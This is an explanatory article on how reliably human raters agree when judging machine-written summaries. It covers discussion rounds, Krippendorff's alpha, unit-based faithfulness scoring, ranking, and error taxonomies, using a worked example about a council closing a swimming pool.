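For *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues collected ratings of news summaries generated by 16 neural models dating from 2017 to 2019. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (meaning faithfulness), fluency and relevance. The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the same instructions, but only the experts did a second round.

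A gap of more than two points between two experts' scores triggered a recheck. If the scores were 5, 5 and 2, only the expert who gave the 2 had to look again. If they were 5, 3 and 1, with no clear outlier, all three did. During the recheck, the experts could see each other's first-round scores. The researchers asked them to stay critical and to discuss contested summaries when necessary, but nobody had to change a score. The researchers acknowledged that showing the scores could pull raters towards the first-round average.

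Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts in the first round. After the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71.

The experts' low starting point doesn't mean they were worse raters than the crowd workers. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four dimensions, perhaps because their overall impression influenced each score. For example, one summary was factually correct but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

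Rechecking only the widest gaps between scores can raise alpha a great deal, because *SummEval* used the version of alpha for evenly spaced scores, which squares the difference between each pair of scores. A summary scored 5, 5 and 2 adds as much to the observed disagreement as nine summaries scored 5, 5 and 4. Very wide gaps are also the most likely to come from a slip or an overlooked error, so it makes sense for the experts to recheck them.

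Raters still disagreed most about relevance and coherence after the second round. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, later calculated alpha for each dimension from the published expert ratings, which are presumably the second-round ones. Alpha was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. It was no higher for coherence than for consistency, so the average across the four dimensions is at most 0.65, which is below 0.71.

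The higher overall figure may come partly from a different distance formula and partly from pooling the dimensions. Most systems averaged about 4.8 or more for fluency but below 4 for coherence. Pooling these scores widens their spread, which raises alpha. For the *SummEval* relevance scores, 0.40 is the better figure to use.

### Discussing until the scores are close

Two later studies went further and required raters to bring their scores closer together. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, Siledar, Nath and colleagues (2024) had three master's students rate summaries of customer reviews for 32 Amazon products. Each product had 13 summaries, one written by a person and the others by models including GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The students scored them from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. If any two scores differed by two or more points, the students discussed the summary until all three scores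 were within one point of each other.

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to summaries from newer systems, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. The summaries combined reviews with product descriptions and specifications. Three raters scored 14 summaries for each of 50 products.

| Dimension | 2024, alone | 2024, after discussion | 2025, alone | 2025, after discussion |
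|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Coverage of the main aspects | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Matching the reviewers' sentiment | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

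(All figures are Krippendorff's alpha.)

In both studies, agreement on specificity was lowest at the start and rose most. A dimension with low agreement has more scores that are two points apart, so the raters had to change more scores. The larger gain may therefore not mean that discussion works best on subjective questions.

Discussion can't explain the higher starting point in 2025, because those raters had not yet discussed their scores. Attri and colleagues suggest that faithfulness may have been easier to judge when raters could check claims against a product's specifications. But the two studies used different raters, products and summaries, so the reason is unclear.

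*This Suits You the Best* (2025), a study of summaries that compare products, reports a similar increase in agreement over two rounds. The average correlation between pairs of raters rose from between 0.39 and 0.59 in the first round, depending on the dimension, to between 0.75 and 0.80 in the second.

### How much of the gain comes from the rule?

Suppose raters A, B and C score four summaries. A and B give similar scores, while C disagrees with them on every summary. Under the 2024 rule, they have to discuss all four. Nobody rereads a source or offers a reason, and someone changes their score just enough to end the discussion.

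| Summary | Scores given alone (A, B, C) | If C gives way | If A and B give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 3 | 5, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Alpha | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

With squared distances, the average disagreement within a summary (Do) is initially 3.67 and the average over all pairs of scores (De) is 3.45, so alpha is 1 − 3.67 / 3.45, or −0.06. If C gives way, Do falls to 0.67 and De to 2.73, which raises alpha to 0.76. Agreement rises from "poor" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, even though nobody has learned anything about the summaries.

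Alpha also rises if A and B give way to C, but by less, because the scores then cover a narrower range. If only C noticed a false claim in summary 2, alpha is therefore higher when C gives way to the two raters who missed it.

The rule also sets a minimum for alpha. When three scores lie within one point of each other, at most two of the three pairs can differ, and only by one point, so Do cannot exceed 2/3. Siledar and colleagues report the typical gap between each pair of raters, which lets us estimate the minimum for their data. For relevance, the gaps and the final alpha of 0.79 imply a De of about 2.1, assuming they used squared distances. The lowest alpha the rule allows with that De is 1 − 0.67 / 2.1, or about 0.68. The first-round alpha was 0.50, so following the rule guaranteed more than half of the rise.

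The students' agreement on how to rank the summaries rose less than alpha did. On fluency, alpha rose from 0.55 to 0.84, but the average rank correlation between pairs of students rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. For that dimension, the discussions seem to have helped the students agree more on how high to score than on which summaries were better.

Raters' scores would probably move closer together if they rescored the summaries alone, without any discussion. Researchers select these summaries because the scores are far apart, and some of those scores result from accidents, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong score. A study could separate this effect from that of discussion by randomly choosing half of the flagged summaries for discussion and having raters rescore the other half alone, but none of the studies above did this.

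Siledar and colleagues describe the improvement "as expected", which is fair. Attri and colleagues go too far when they treat the rise as evidence that their evaluation framework is robust. Their raters had to keep talking until the scores were close, so the second-round alpha would have been high even with a poor framework.

### New summaries after the discussion

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, used discussion differently. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca wrote plain-language summaries of randomized medical trials. Two fifth-year medical students scored how accurately each summary described the patients (population), the treatment (intervention), what the researchers compared it with (comparator), and what they measured (outcome). The scale had four points, from missing to accurate.

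Agreement on the first 30 summaries was low, though the paper doesn't give the figure. The researchers then wrote clearer and more detailed instructions, and the students rescored those 30 summaries independently and rated 30 more. Agreement improved, but the students still often disagreed about population and outcome.

Next, the researchers showed the students the summaries from the second batch that they had disagreed on most, and asked them to agree on how to rate them. The students then rescored the earlier summaries again, independently, and rated 15 new ones that they had never discussed.

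The study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets the agreement expected by chance at 1/k when there are k possible answers. With four answers, that is 25%, however often the raters choose each one. Randolph's kappa therefore avoids the sharp drop that other kappas show when nearly every summary gets the same score.

| Element | All 75 summaries, after discussion | The 15 new summaries | Difference |
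|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Intervention | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Comparator | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Agreement on new summaries is the better test because the raters have no earlier scores to remember or reconcile. They can agree more only if they have learned something that applies to other summaries, such as what counts as a "critical" detail about the patients. Raters also don't discuss most of the summaries in a dataset. Only 75 of the 345 summaries in *FACTPICO* were rated by both students, so the figures for the 15 new ones are the best guide to how reliable the ratings of the other 270 are.

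Joseph and colleagues conclude that the discussion was effective because the figures were higher on the new summaries. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Both sets of figures date from after the discussion, and the 75 summaries include the 15 new ones. The new summaries may also have been easier to rate. With four possible answers, one more match among 15 summaries raises kappa by 0.09, so the differences for population and comparator each amount to about one summary, the difference for outcome to half a summary, and the difference for intervention to a little over two.

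The students never discussed one question, whether a summary reported the trial's findings correctly, and kappa for that question was 0.47 over all 75 summaries. This is lower than any of the four figures on the new summaries, as we would expect if discussion helped, but the question may also be harder. The rewritten instructions and extra practice could have improved the ratings too.

The students agreed less on the full set, most of which they had scored before, than on the new summaries. That result would have been very unlikely if their final scores had to be within one point of each other. In *FACTPICO*, the students had to agree during the discussion but rated alone afterwards, so their ratings could still differ.

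### What discussion can fix

In some disagreements, one rater is right and the others have missed something. In the Harwick pool example, two raters might pass the summary while a third notices that it calls a 5–4 vote unanimous. Once the third rater points to the vote count, the others have a good reason to change their scores, whereas a majority vote would have passed the summary. Discussion also reveals misread instructions. A rater who has been lowering faithfulness scores for missing details may not realize this is wrong until a colleague asks why an accurate summary got a 2.

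*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, a review of research on COVID-19 policies, provides some evidence that groups find problems that individuals miss. Three reviewers independently assessed how well each study supported its conclusions, then agreed on a joint rating. Their independent overall ratings agreed little, with an alpha of 0.16. For 11 of the 36 articles, at least one reviewer thought the study didn't meet the inclusion criteria, a kind of misunderstanding that discussion can clear up.

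The joint rating for overall strength matched the lowest independent rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. If the reviewers had simply compromised, their joint ratings would have been nearer the middle of the independent ones. The paper describes this as a strong sign that reviewers identify more problems through discussion than by working alone. That is the natural interpretation if a low rating usually meant that someone had found a real flaw. However, the group could also have been deferring to its harshest member, and the comparison didn't independently check which ratings were right.

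### Agreement within a group and between groups

Research on expert reviewing suggests that two groups that discuss the same item separately often don't end up closer together, although they should if discussion helps raters find the right answer. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, summarize several studies of scientific peer review in which discussion raised agreement within each group but not between groups. Often the groups moved further apart.

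In one study, thirteen physicians reviewed the hospital records of patients who had suffered serious complications. Each judged alone whether medical care had caused the problem, then discussed the cases with a partner and rated them again. After discussion, partners agreed much more with each other but only slightly more with physicians from other pairs. On a scale where 1 means perfect reliability, agreement on whether care had caused the problem rose from 0.46 to 0.71 between partners and from 0.36 to 0.40 across pairs. Agreement on the overall quality of care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 between partners and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs.

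Even before discussing a case, partners agreed with each other more than with other physicians. People who regularly work together apparently develop shared habits of judgment. Such habits can also affect the fresh-summary test in *FACTPICO*, because two raters who have adopted the same private convention will agree on new summaries too. A stronger test would compare the raters' judgments with those of raters from another team who had the same written instructions.

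Research on grant panels has produced similar results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* notes that discussion generally brings scores closer together, but by some estimates moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Judging a grant proposal involves more opinion and prediction than checking a summary against its source, so these results probably apply better to ratings of relevance or specificity than to ratings of faithfulness.

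When a group's agreement doesn't carry over to other groups, its members may have deferred to a confident, senior or early speaker. Stelmakh and colleagues tested the effect of speaking first at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, with 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers. They randomly divided the papers into two sets. For each paper in one set, they asked the reviewer with the most positive initial opinion to open the discussion. For each paper in the other set, they asked the reviewer with the most negative initial opinion. They found no evidence that the choice of first speaker affected which papers the conference accepted.

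The trial eases concern about the influence of whoever speaks first, but it provides little evidence about the influence of rank or confidence, because the reviewers didn't know each other's names and exchanged written messages only after submitting full reviews. Three raters in a small research group are in a different position. Attri and colleagues' raters, for instance, were at master's, pre-doctoral and doctoral level. If they knew this about each other, the most junior one may have found it hard to keep disagreeing in a discussion that could not end until the scores were close.

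Making raters converge also removes honest disagreement. Two careful people can differ on whether a product summary is specific enough, because one wants battery life in hours and the other only wants to know whether it is good. If they have to bring their scores within one point of each other, the final scores no longer show that readers want different things. Shen and Wan banned discussion of particular scores "to avoid false agreement". Such a ban stops raters from negotiating over individual summaries, but it also stops a rater from telling the others about an error they all need to know about.

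A team can keep more of both benefits by having raters exchange evidence instead of scores. The rater who noticed the false "unanimously" would show the others the sentence about the vote, and they would each rescore alone, without having to agree. None of the summarization studies above compared this with open discussion.

### What to report

A study with a second round should report how well raters agreed before they saw each other's scores. Siledar and colleagues and Attri and colleagues did this for every dimension, so readers can see how much agreement rose. If they had published only the final averages of 0.80 and 0.86, people would have seemed much more consistent in judging these summaries. Studies should also release both sets of scores and note who changed which score, so that others can see whether it was mostly one rater who gave way.

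The choice of round also matters when researchers use human agreement as a yardstick for automatic judges. Siledar and colleagues compare their automatic judges with the average correlation between each student and the mean of all three students. For relevance, they give the human figure as 0.91, which matches the second round. In the first round it was 0.79. Their own prompt for ChatGPT-3.5 reached 0.69, so the gap between machine and human is less than half as large when the students, like the model, have to score alone. (Both human figures are somewhat flattering, because each student's own scores are part of the mean.)

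Whether the second round is worth its cost depends on how the scores will be used. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistent ratings hardly affected the ranking of whole systems but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable. Rechecking large disagreements therefore makes more sense for a team that needs trustworthy scores for single summaries, while a team that only wants to know which system is best may do better to spend the money on more summaries.

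If the discussion is meant to teach raters a shared standard, the study should also report agreement on new summaries that they rate alone afterwards. Fifteen summaries are too few for this, because with four possible answers one extra match changes Randolph's kappa by about 0.09. With 100 summaries, the change is about 0.01. The new summaries should come from the same systems and kinds of source as the earlier ones, since otherwise agreement could rise because they are easier to rate rather than because the raters are better trained.

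## Do narrower questions raise agreement?

Besides using training and discussion, a team can ask raters narrower questions, replacing one score for a whole summary with many small yes/no judgments.

To score a 230-word summary for faithfulness from 1 to 5, a rater has to check perhaps two dozen claims, remember which ones failed, decide how much each failure matters and turn that into a score. Two raters can find the same errors and still give different scores. If they instead answer "does the source support this?" for each clause, the researchers can add up the answers in the same way for everyone.

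Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, define the score as a mean:

faithfulness score = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of units in the summary, and each F is 1 if the source supports its unit and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, so a unit is often a clause. Suppose a longer summary of the Harwick pool story has eight units, and three raters judge them.

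| Unit | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane pool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The vote was unanimous | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The pool will close in March | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An engineer said that repairing the roof would cost £2.1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Councillor Dana Reeve said the nearest other pool is 14 miles away | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The council will run a free bus there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
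| The bus will run on Saturdays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The service will end in December | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Raters A and B give the summary 6/8, or 75 on a 100-point scale. Rater C, who missed the false "unanimous", gives it 7/8, or 87.5. The researchers can see where C differed, which they couldn't have done if the raters had given only a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale.

### The LongEval experiments

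Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of rating for the same 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries, and neural models such as BART and LongT5 wrote the rest. Three raters gave each summary an overall faithfulness score, and three raters judged every unit. The researchers then converted all the scores to a 100-point scale and measured how much the raters' scores for the same summary varied.

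| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary scores | Spread of unit-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

(The spread is the average standard deviation across raters.)

For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying any six consecutive words from the paper. The gain from using units is smallest there. Rewording doesn't seem to explain this, because the story summaries reword their sources even more and show the largest gain.

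Unit-based scores have a smaller spread than whole-summary scores, and they also seem to separate good summaries from bad ones more reliably. To see how much the choice of raters affected the results, Krishna and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and recalculated the correlation between human scores and several automatic metrics. On the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in this correlation was 0.15 with unit judgments and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Correlation doesn't depend on how wide a band the scores cover, so the difference doesn't seem to come from unit-based scores simply clustering in a narrower band. The confidence intervals for each system's average score were also narrower with unit judgments. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so either would have identified the same best system.

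Judging every unit is slow, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if each rater judged a random half of the units. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as scores from all the units did (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters rose by 30–40%. This shortcut worked on models that made many errors. It is riskier with today's leading models, which make far fewer, because a rater who judges a random half of a summary with one false clause will miss the error half the time.

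Highlighting the relevant source passages did not improve raters' accuracy or agreement. The researchers planted errors in 50 units by swapping names or adding negations, and left another 50 unchanged. Raters judged 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the passages by hand. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 without highlights and 0.63 with the hand-picked ones. Accuracy of 93% left little room for improvement, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. The hand-picked highlights cut the median time on the first five units of a summary from 116 seconds per unit to 60, but the advantage disappeared as raters got to know the story. Tools like the one Ding and colleagues built may therefore save the most time on short summaries, where raters have less chance to get to know the source. Almost all the raters whom Krishna and colleagues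 questioned said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

### Averaging or clearer questions?

The mean of many judgments varies less than a single judgment, even if each question is no clearer than before, and this effect could be large. All three raters gave the same answer on 82% of the story units (a kappa of 0.74) and split two to one on the other 18%. If "yes" counts as 100 and "no" as 0, these answers have a standard deviation of about 24 points on a single unit, compared with 18.5 for whole summaries.

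Krishna and colleagues count two or three units in a 24-word summary, so the average story summary, at 227 words, probably has about 24. If disagreements are independent across units, averaging divides the spread by the square root of 24, to about 5 points. The observed spread was 6.8. For the biomedical papers, where all three raters agreed on 74% of units, the same calculation gives about 6.4 points, and the observed spread was 7.3. Disagreements cancelling out can therefore explain most of the stability of the unit-based scores.

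That doesn't make the method a statistical trick. Someone who scores a whole summary is also weighing up some two dozen claims, so misjudgments ought to cancel out there as well. The whole-summary scores spread much further, presumably because raters skip some claims and weigh the others in their own ways. Going unit by unit forces them to look at each claim and fixes how it counts. But the advantage depends on having enough units. When raters judged 30% or fewer of the units in the biomedical summaries, the unit-based scores varied more than the whole-summary ones. (Each rater got a different random selection, which accounts for some of that variation.)

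Besides the size of the question, the two methods differed in their raters and scales. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary scores from an earlier study, whose raters had used a scale from 1 to 100. Different people judged the units, after scoring at least 85% on a qualification test, and they saw highlighted source passages. For the biomedical papers, the team hired new people for the whole-summary scores, so that earlier unit judgments wouldn't influence them, and used a scale from 0 to 5. The largest drop in spread, on the stories, may therefore be partly due to the 100-point scale, which leaves a lot of room for personal scoring habits. Although both methods were used on the same summaries, the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effects of the raters and the scale.

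Narrow questions don't make up for poor raters. On the team's qualification test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged only 62% of units correctly, when guessing would give about 50%, and their kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71.

Asking about a single sentence also doesn't help much if raters disagree about what the question means. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and four open models summarize interviews and council meetings. Professional linguistic annotators then judged whether the dialogue stated or implied individual summary sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings. Many disagreements arose because a rater had marked a sentence as unfaithful when the summary was merely incomplete or the sentence didn't address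 the topic.

### Partial credit or a strict rule

LongEval's score gives the eight-unit pool summary 75 out of 100, but the summary fails under the usual definition of faithfulness, which requires the source to support everything in a summary. Both results can come from the same unit judgments. Taking their mean gives partial credit, while taking their minimum fails the whole summary if any unit gets a 0. Tang and colleagues used the strict rule for their overall labels.

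People who give one label to a whole summary seem to lean towards partial credit, even when the definition is strict. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, by having five language models judge every sentence. On two collections, the human labels correlated more closely with the mean of the sentence judgments than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

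The correlations alone aren't conclusive, because the models sometimes misjudged sentences and a false alarm affects the minimum score more than the mean. The team also checked by hand a sample of summaries that people had judged faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful. This confirms that whole-summary labels miss errors, but it doesn't show how often, because the sample included only the most suspicious cases.

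The choice of rule strongly affects agreement. Suppose two raters each wrongly reject 2% of good units, independently of each other. On a flawless summary with 24 units, each rater's mean score will average 98 out of 100. Under the strict rule, each rater passes such a summary only 62% of the time, and the two agree 53% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would match. A team that needs strict verdicts should therefore have raters recheck the units that caused a failure.

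### Content units and the Pyramid method

Relevance is harder to divide into narrower questions, because raters must first decide what is important. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) left that decision to several people who each summarized the same source. In their Pyramid method, annotators find content that recurs across these reference summaries, even if worded differently, and give each piece a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it.

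Suppose four people summarize the pool story. All four mention the closure, three mention the repair bill, three the narrow vote, two the free bus and one the distance to the next pool. A machine summary that contains the closure, the bus and the distance weighs 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The three heaviest units weigh 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the summary scores 0.7.

In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) measured agreement between pairs of untrained raters who looked for these units, under time pressure, in summaries from a 2005 competition. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across six sets of articles. The scores based on the two raters' judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.92, so here too some of the disagreement about single units cancelled out.

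The paper also shows why one reference summary isn't enough. Using ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles, the researchers compared pairs of summaries against pyramids built from different numbers of references. The result differed from the nine-reference result 35% of the time with one reference and 10% of the time with five.

Even so, later versions often use only one reference summary. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke a single reference summary for each text into about as many small facts as they could, and dropped the weights. The researchers wrote out all of the roughly 21,800 facts themselves. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test then decided whether each fact appeared in a machine summary, and the summary's score was the share of facts that did.

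For comparison, the researchers asked the same pool of workers to score 12 neural systems' summaries of 100 of the articles on a 1–5 scale.

| What the raters judged | Answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one unit appears in the summary | Yes/no | 0.75 |
| How closely the summary's content matches the reference | 1–5 | 0.27 |
| How well the summary covers the article's important content | 1–5 | 0.22 |
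| How good the summary seems, without seeing the article | 1–5 | 0.35 |

This is better evidence for narrow questions than LongEval's, because the raters came from the same pool and alpha was 0.75 for single units, before any averaging. The comparison is still imperfect, because the alpha for units covers two further datasets and the raters who gave 1–5 scores saw the summaries from all the systems together.

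Part of the gain comes from raters no longer having to decide what matters in the article, because the reference writer has already done so. Across the 12 systems, unit scores (adjusted for summary length) had a correlation of −0.09 with the raters' scores for coverage of the article. In a smaller comparison of four models, GPT-3 came first on coverage of the article and last on units. The coverage scores aren't a safe standard either, because they had a correlation of 0.93 with how much raters liked the summaries before seeing the article. But a team that switches to units to raise agreement may also be switching to a different measure of quality.

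### Smaller units still

A summary can get part of a short fact right. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine, while the machine summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The unit "British firm developed the vaccine" is missing, so the summary gets no credit for saying that someone developed it. QAPyramid splits the unit into two question-and-answer pairs, "Who developed something? A British firm" and "What did someone develop? The vaccine", and the summary gets credit for the second.

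Crowd workers wrote these pairs for each verb in 500 reference summaries, and the researchers kept a pair only if two other workers approved it. Each reference had 17 pairs on average, compared with 11 of Liu and colleagues' units. For 21% of verbs, a machine summary contained some of the pairs but not all, so the pairs captured differences that larger units would have missed. But they didn't raise agreement. On summaries from ten systems, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, alpha was 0.74, almost the same as for the larger units. Dividing questions that already concern a single fact seems to make scores more precise without making raters more consistent.

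Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, use similar pairs to check faithfulness with a protocol named QASemConsistency. Software splits the machine's text, rather than a reference, into pairs, and raters decide whether the source supports each one. "The council voted unanimously" would become "Who voted? The council" and "How did someone vote? Unanimously", and the source supports only the first. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for news summaries by BART and PEGASUS, 0.79 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from AI search engines.

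The researchers compared these figures with those from two earlier datasets, in which kappa was 0.58 for judging sentences and 0.35 for marking unfaithful words. The comparison is loose because the new raters had received detailed training and personal feedback. A more direct comparison comes from 74 summaries that both the new raters and the word-markers had checked. The new raters found unsupported pairs in ten summaries that the word-markers had passed. The researchers reviewed these ten and judged that seven did contain errors, two could be read either way and one was a rater's mistake. Raters are evidently less likely to overlook some errors when asked about each detail separately.

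Researchers still use unit-based rating for current systems. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, two raters judged single facts from the minutes and gave a one-line reason for each judgment.

### Writing the key points first

Tang and colleagues found another problem with whole-summary scores when they tried to rate completeness from 1 to 5. The order in which raters saw the summaries affected what they thought an ideal summary should include. A point that seemed minor at first might look essential after two later summaries mentioned it, so the rater had to go back and change earlier scores.

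The team therefore asked the rater to read the dialogue and write down the key points on a topic before judging any summaries of it. The rater then marked which points each summary contained, and the summary's score was the share of points it included. This should keep one rater's standard consistent across summaries, but two raters could still choose different points. Merging several people's lists was impractical, so the team used only one rater per task and has no agreement figure for completeness. For relevance, the team kept a 1–5 scale. Agreement was so low that the team merged the five scores into two categories, and even then Cohen's kappa was only 0.25 for the interviews and 0.37 for the meetings.

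### Ranking whole summaries

Coherence depends on how sentences fit together, so raters can't judge it one sentence at a time. A team can make coherence easier to judge by asking raters to compare summaries instead of scoring them. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested this on 100 news articles, each with a human-written summary and one from each of four neural systems. Some raters scored the summaries on a seven-point Likert scale, while others ranked the five summaries of an article from best to worst, without ties. Three raters judged each summary under each method.

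| Quality | Alpha, seven-point scale | Alpha, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetitiveness | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Ranking removes the difference between strict and lenient raters, since everyone has to use each position once. That probably helps with coherence, which varied a good deal between summaries. For repetitiveness, most scores on the seven-point scale were 7, meaning no repetition. Raters who had to rank several summaries without repetition had to order them arbitrarily, and some told the researchers that this made the task difficult.

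Ranking also needed less working time than scoring to give reliable results for coherence, but more for repetitiveness. The study is one of the better controlled comparisons of question formats because it used the same articles, summaries and design for both methods. Its results imply that forced ranking suits qualities on which current systems still differ clearly. If most summaries are equally fluent, a scale or a ranking that allows ties is safer.

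### What the narrower questions cost

Krishna and colleagues' raters took a median of 41 seconds per unit without highlights, or roughly 16 minutes for a story summary of 24 units. The instructions for whole-summary ratings of biomedical papers allowed 35 minutes to read the paper and rate three summaries, or about 12 minutes per summary. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rating by unit adds only modest time when the source is long and raters have to read it anyway.

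Preparing the units can take more work. Liu and colleagues' project took over 150 hours of in-house work. Software can do the splitting, as in QASemConsistency, and a well-designed form can reduce the number of judgments raters have to make. Cattan and colleagues' raters first checked whether the source mentioned each answer. If a summary referred to "a woman" and the source mentioned no woman, every question-answer pair with that answer failed automatically.

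People also disagree about where one fact ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people independently broke three documents into facts, and their agreement varied widely even though the researchers had revised the guidelines several times. Most of the studies above avoid this problem by giving all raters the same list of units. The agreement figure then no longer reflects this disagreement, but how the text is split still affects the score. If another team split the pool summary's six correct units into ten, the summary would score 10/12 (83%) instead of 6/8 (75%), with the same two errors.

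Equal weights are a more serious problem. A wrong end date for the bus lowers the pool summary's score as much as the false "unanimous" does, and in a medical summary, a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong publication year. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving critical units more weight, but note that importance varies between fields and readers. The original Pyramid weights cover only content that the reference writers included, so they don't measure how harmful an invented claim is. Smaller units can make the problem worse, because QAPyramid's equal weights may let many minor details outweigh the main point.

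Finally, judging units separately can miss some errors. The first pool summary said that the council voted to close the pool *because* the repair would cost £2.1 million. If the researchers cut the sentence at "because", they get one unit about the vote and another about the cost. The source supports both, but nobody judges whether the cost was the reason for the vote. Omissions can also mislead when every unit is true. "The council will run a free bus" is true, but without "on Saturdays until September" it may sound like a permanent daily service. A protocol can address such cases by adding a question about the whole summary after the unit judgments, such as whether it would give a reader a false impression. Raters will probably agree less on that question than on the others.

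## Can raters agree on where an error is and what kind it is?

When a rater answers "no" to a faithfulness question, researchers learn that something is wrong with the summary, but not what. In many protocols, the rater therefore also highlights the wrong words, called an error *span*, and then picks the type of error from a list, called a *taxonomy*. Developers can use these answers to see what their system gets wrong, and researchers can check whether the rater had a good reason for failing the summary.

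The first sentence of the Harwick summary reads: "Harwick's council voted unanimously to close the Mill Lane pool because repairing its roof would cost £2.1 million." Suppose three raters all fail it, so they agree perfectly on the yes/no question. One highlights "unanimously" and reports a wrong detail about how the council voted. Another highlights "voted unanimously" and reports a wrong description of the event. These first two have noticed the same mistake, but their highlights and labels differ. The third highlights "because", a causal link the source doesn't support.

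### Lists of error types

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses linguistic theory to divide factual errors into seven types. The examples below apply its definitions to the pool story.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or relation | The council voted to repair the pool. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | An engineer said the nearest other pool is 14 miles away. |
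| Circumstance | A detail such as time, place or manner | The pool will close in September. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar reference has the wrong antecedent, or none | She voted against the closure. (The summary hasn't mentioned Reeve.) |
| Discourse link | The connection between statements, such as cause or order | The council voted to close the pool because the nearest other one is 14 miles away. |
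| Out of article | The source doesn't contain the information | Residents have started a petition. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The pool closing have voted Saturdays. |

On this list, "unanimously" is a circumstance error, because it concerns the manner of the vote.

For their summaries of interviews and council meetings, Tang and colleagues needed error types that suit conversation. One is stating an opinion as fact. In one interview, a travel expert said he thought airlines had forfeited their right to operate without government intervention, and a summary presented this as established. Another is a reasoning error, such as giving 300,000 as the total of three carmakers' job cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000. A tense or modality error turns "could allow students to graduate" into "has allowed". Another type covers subtle shifts in meaning, such as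 writing that a trial is set to "begin" when, according to the source, it is resuming.

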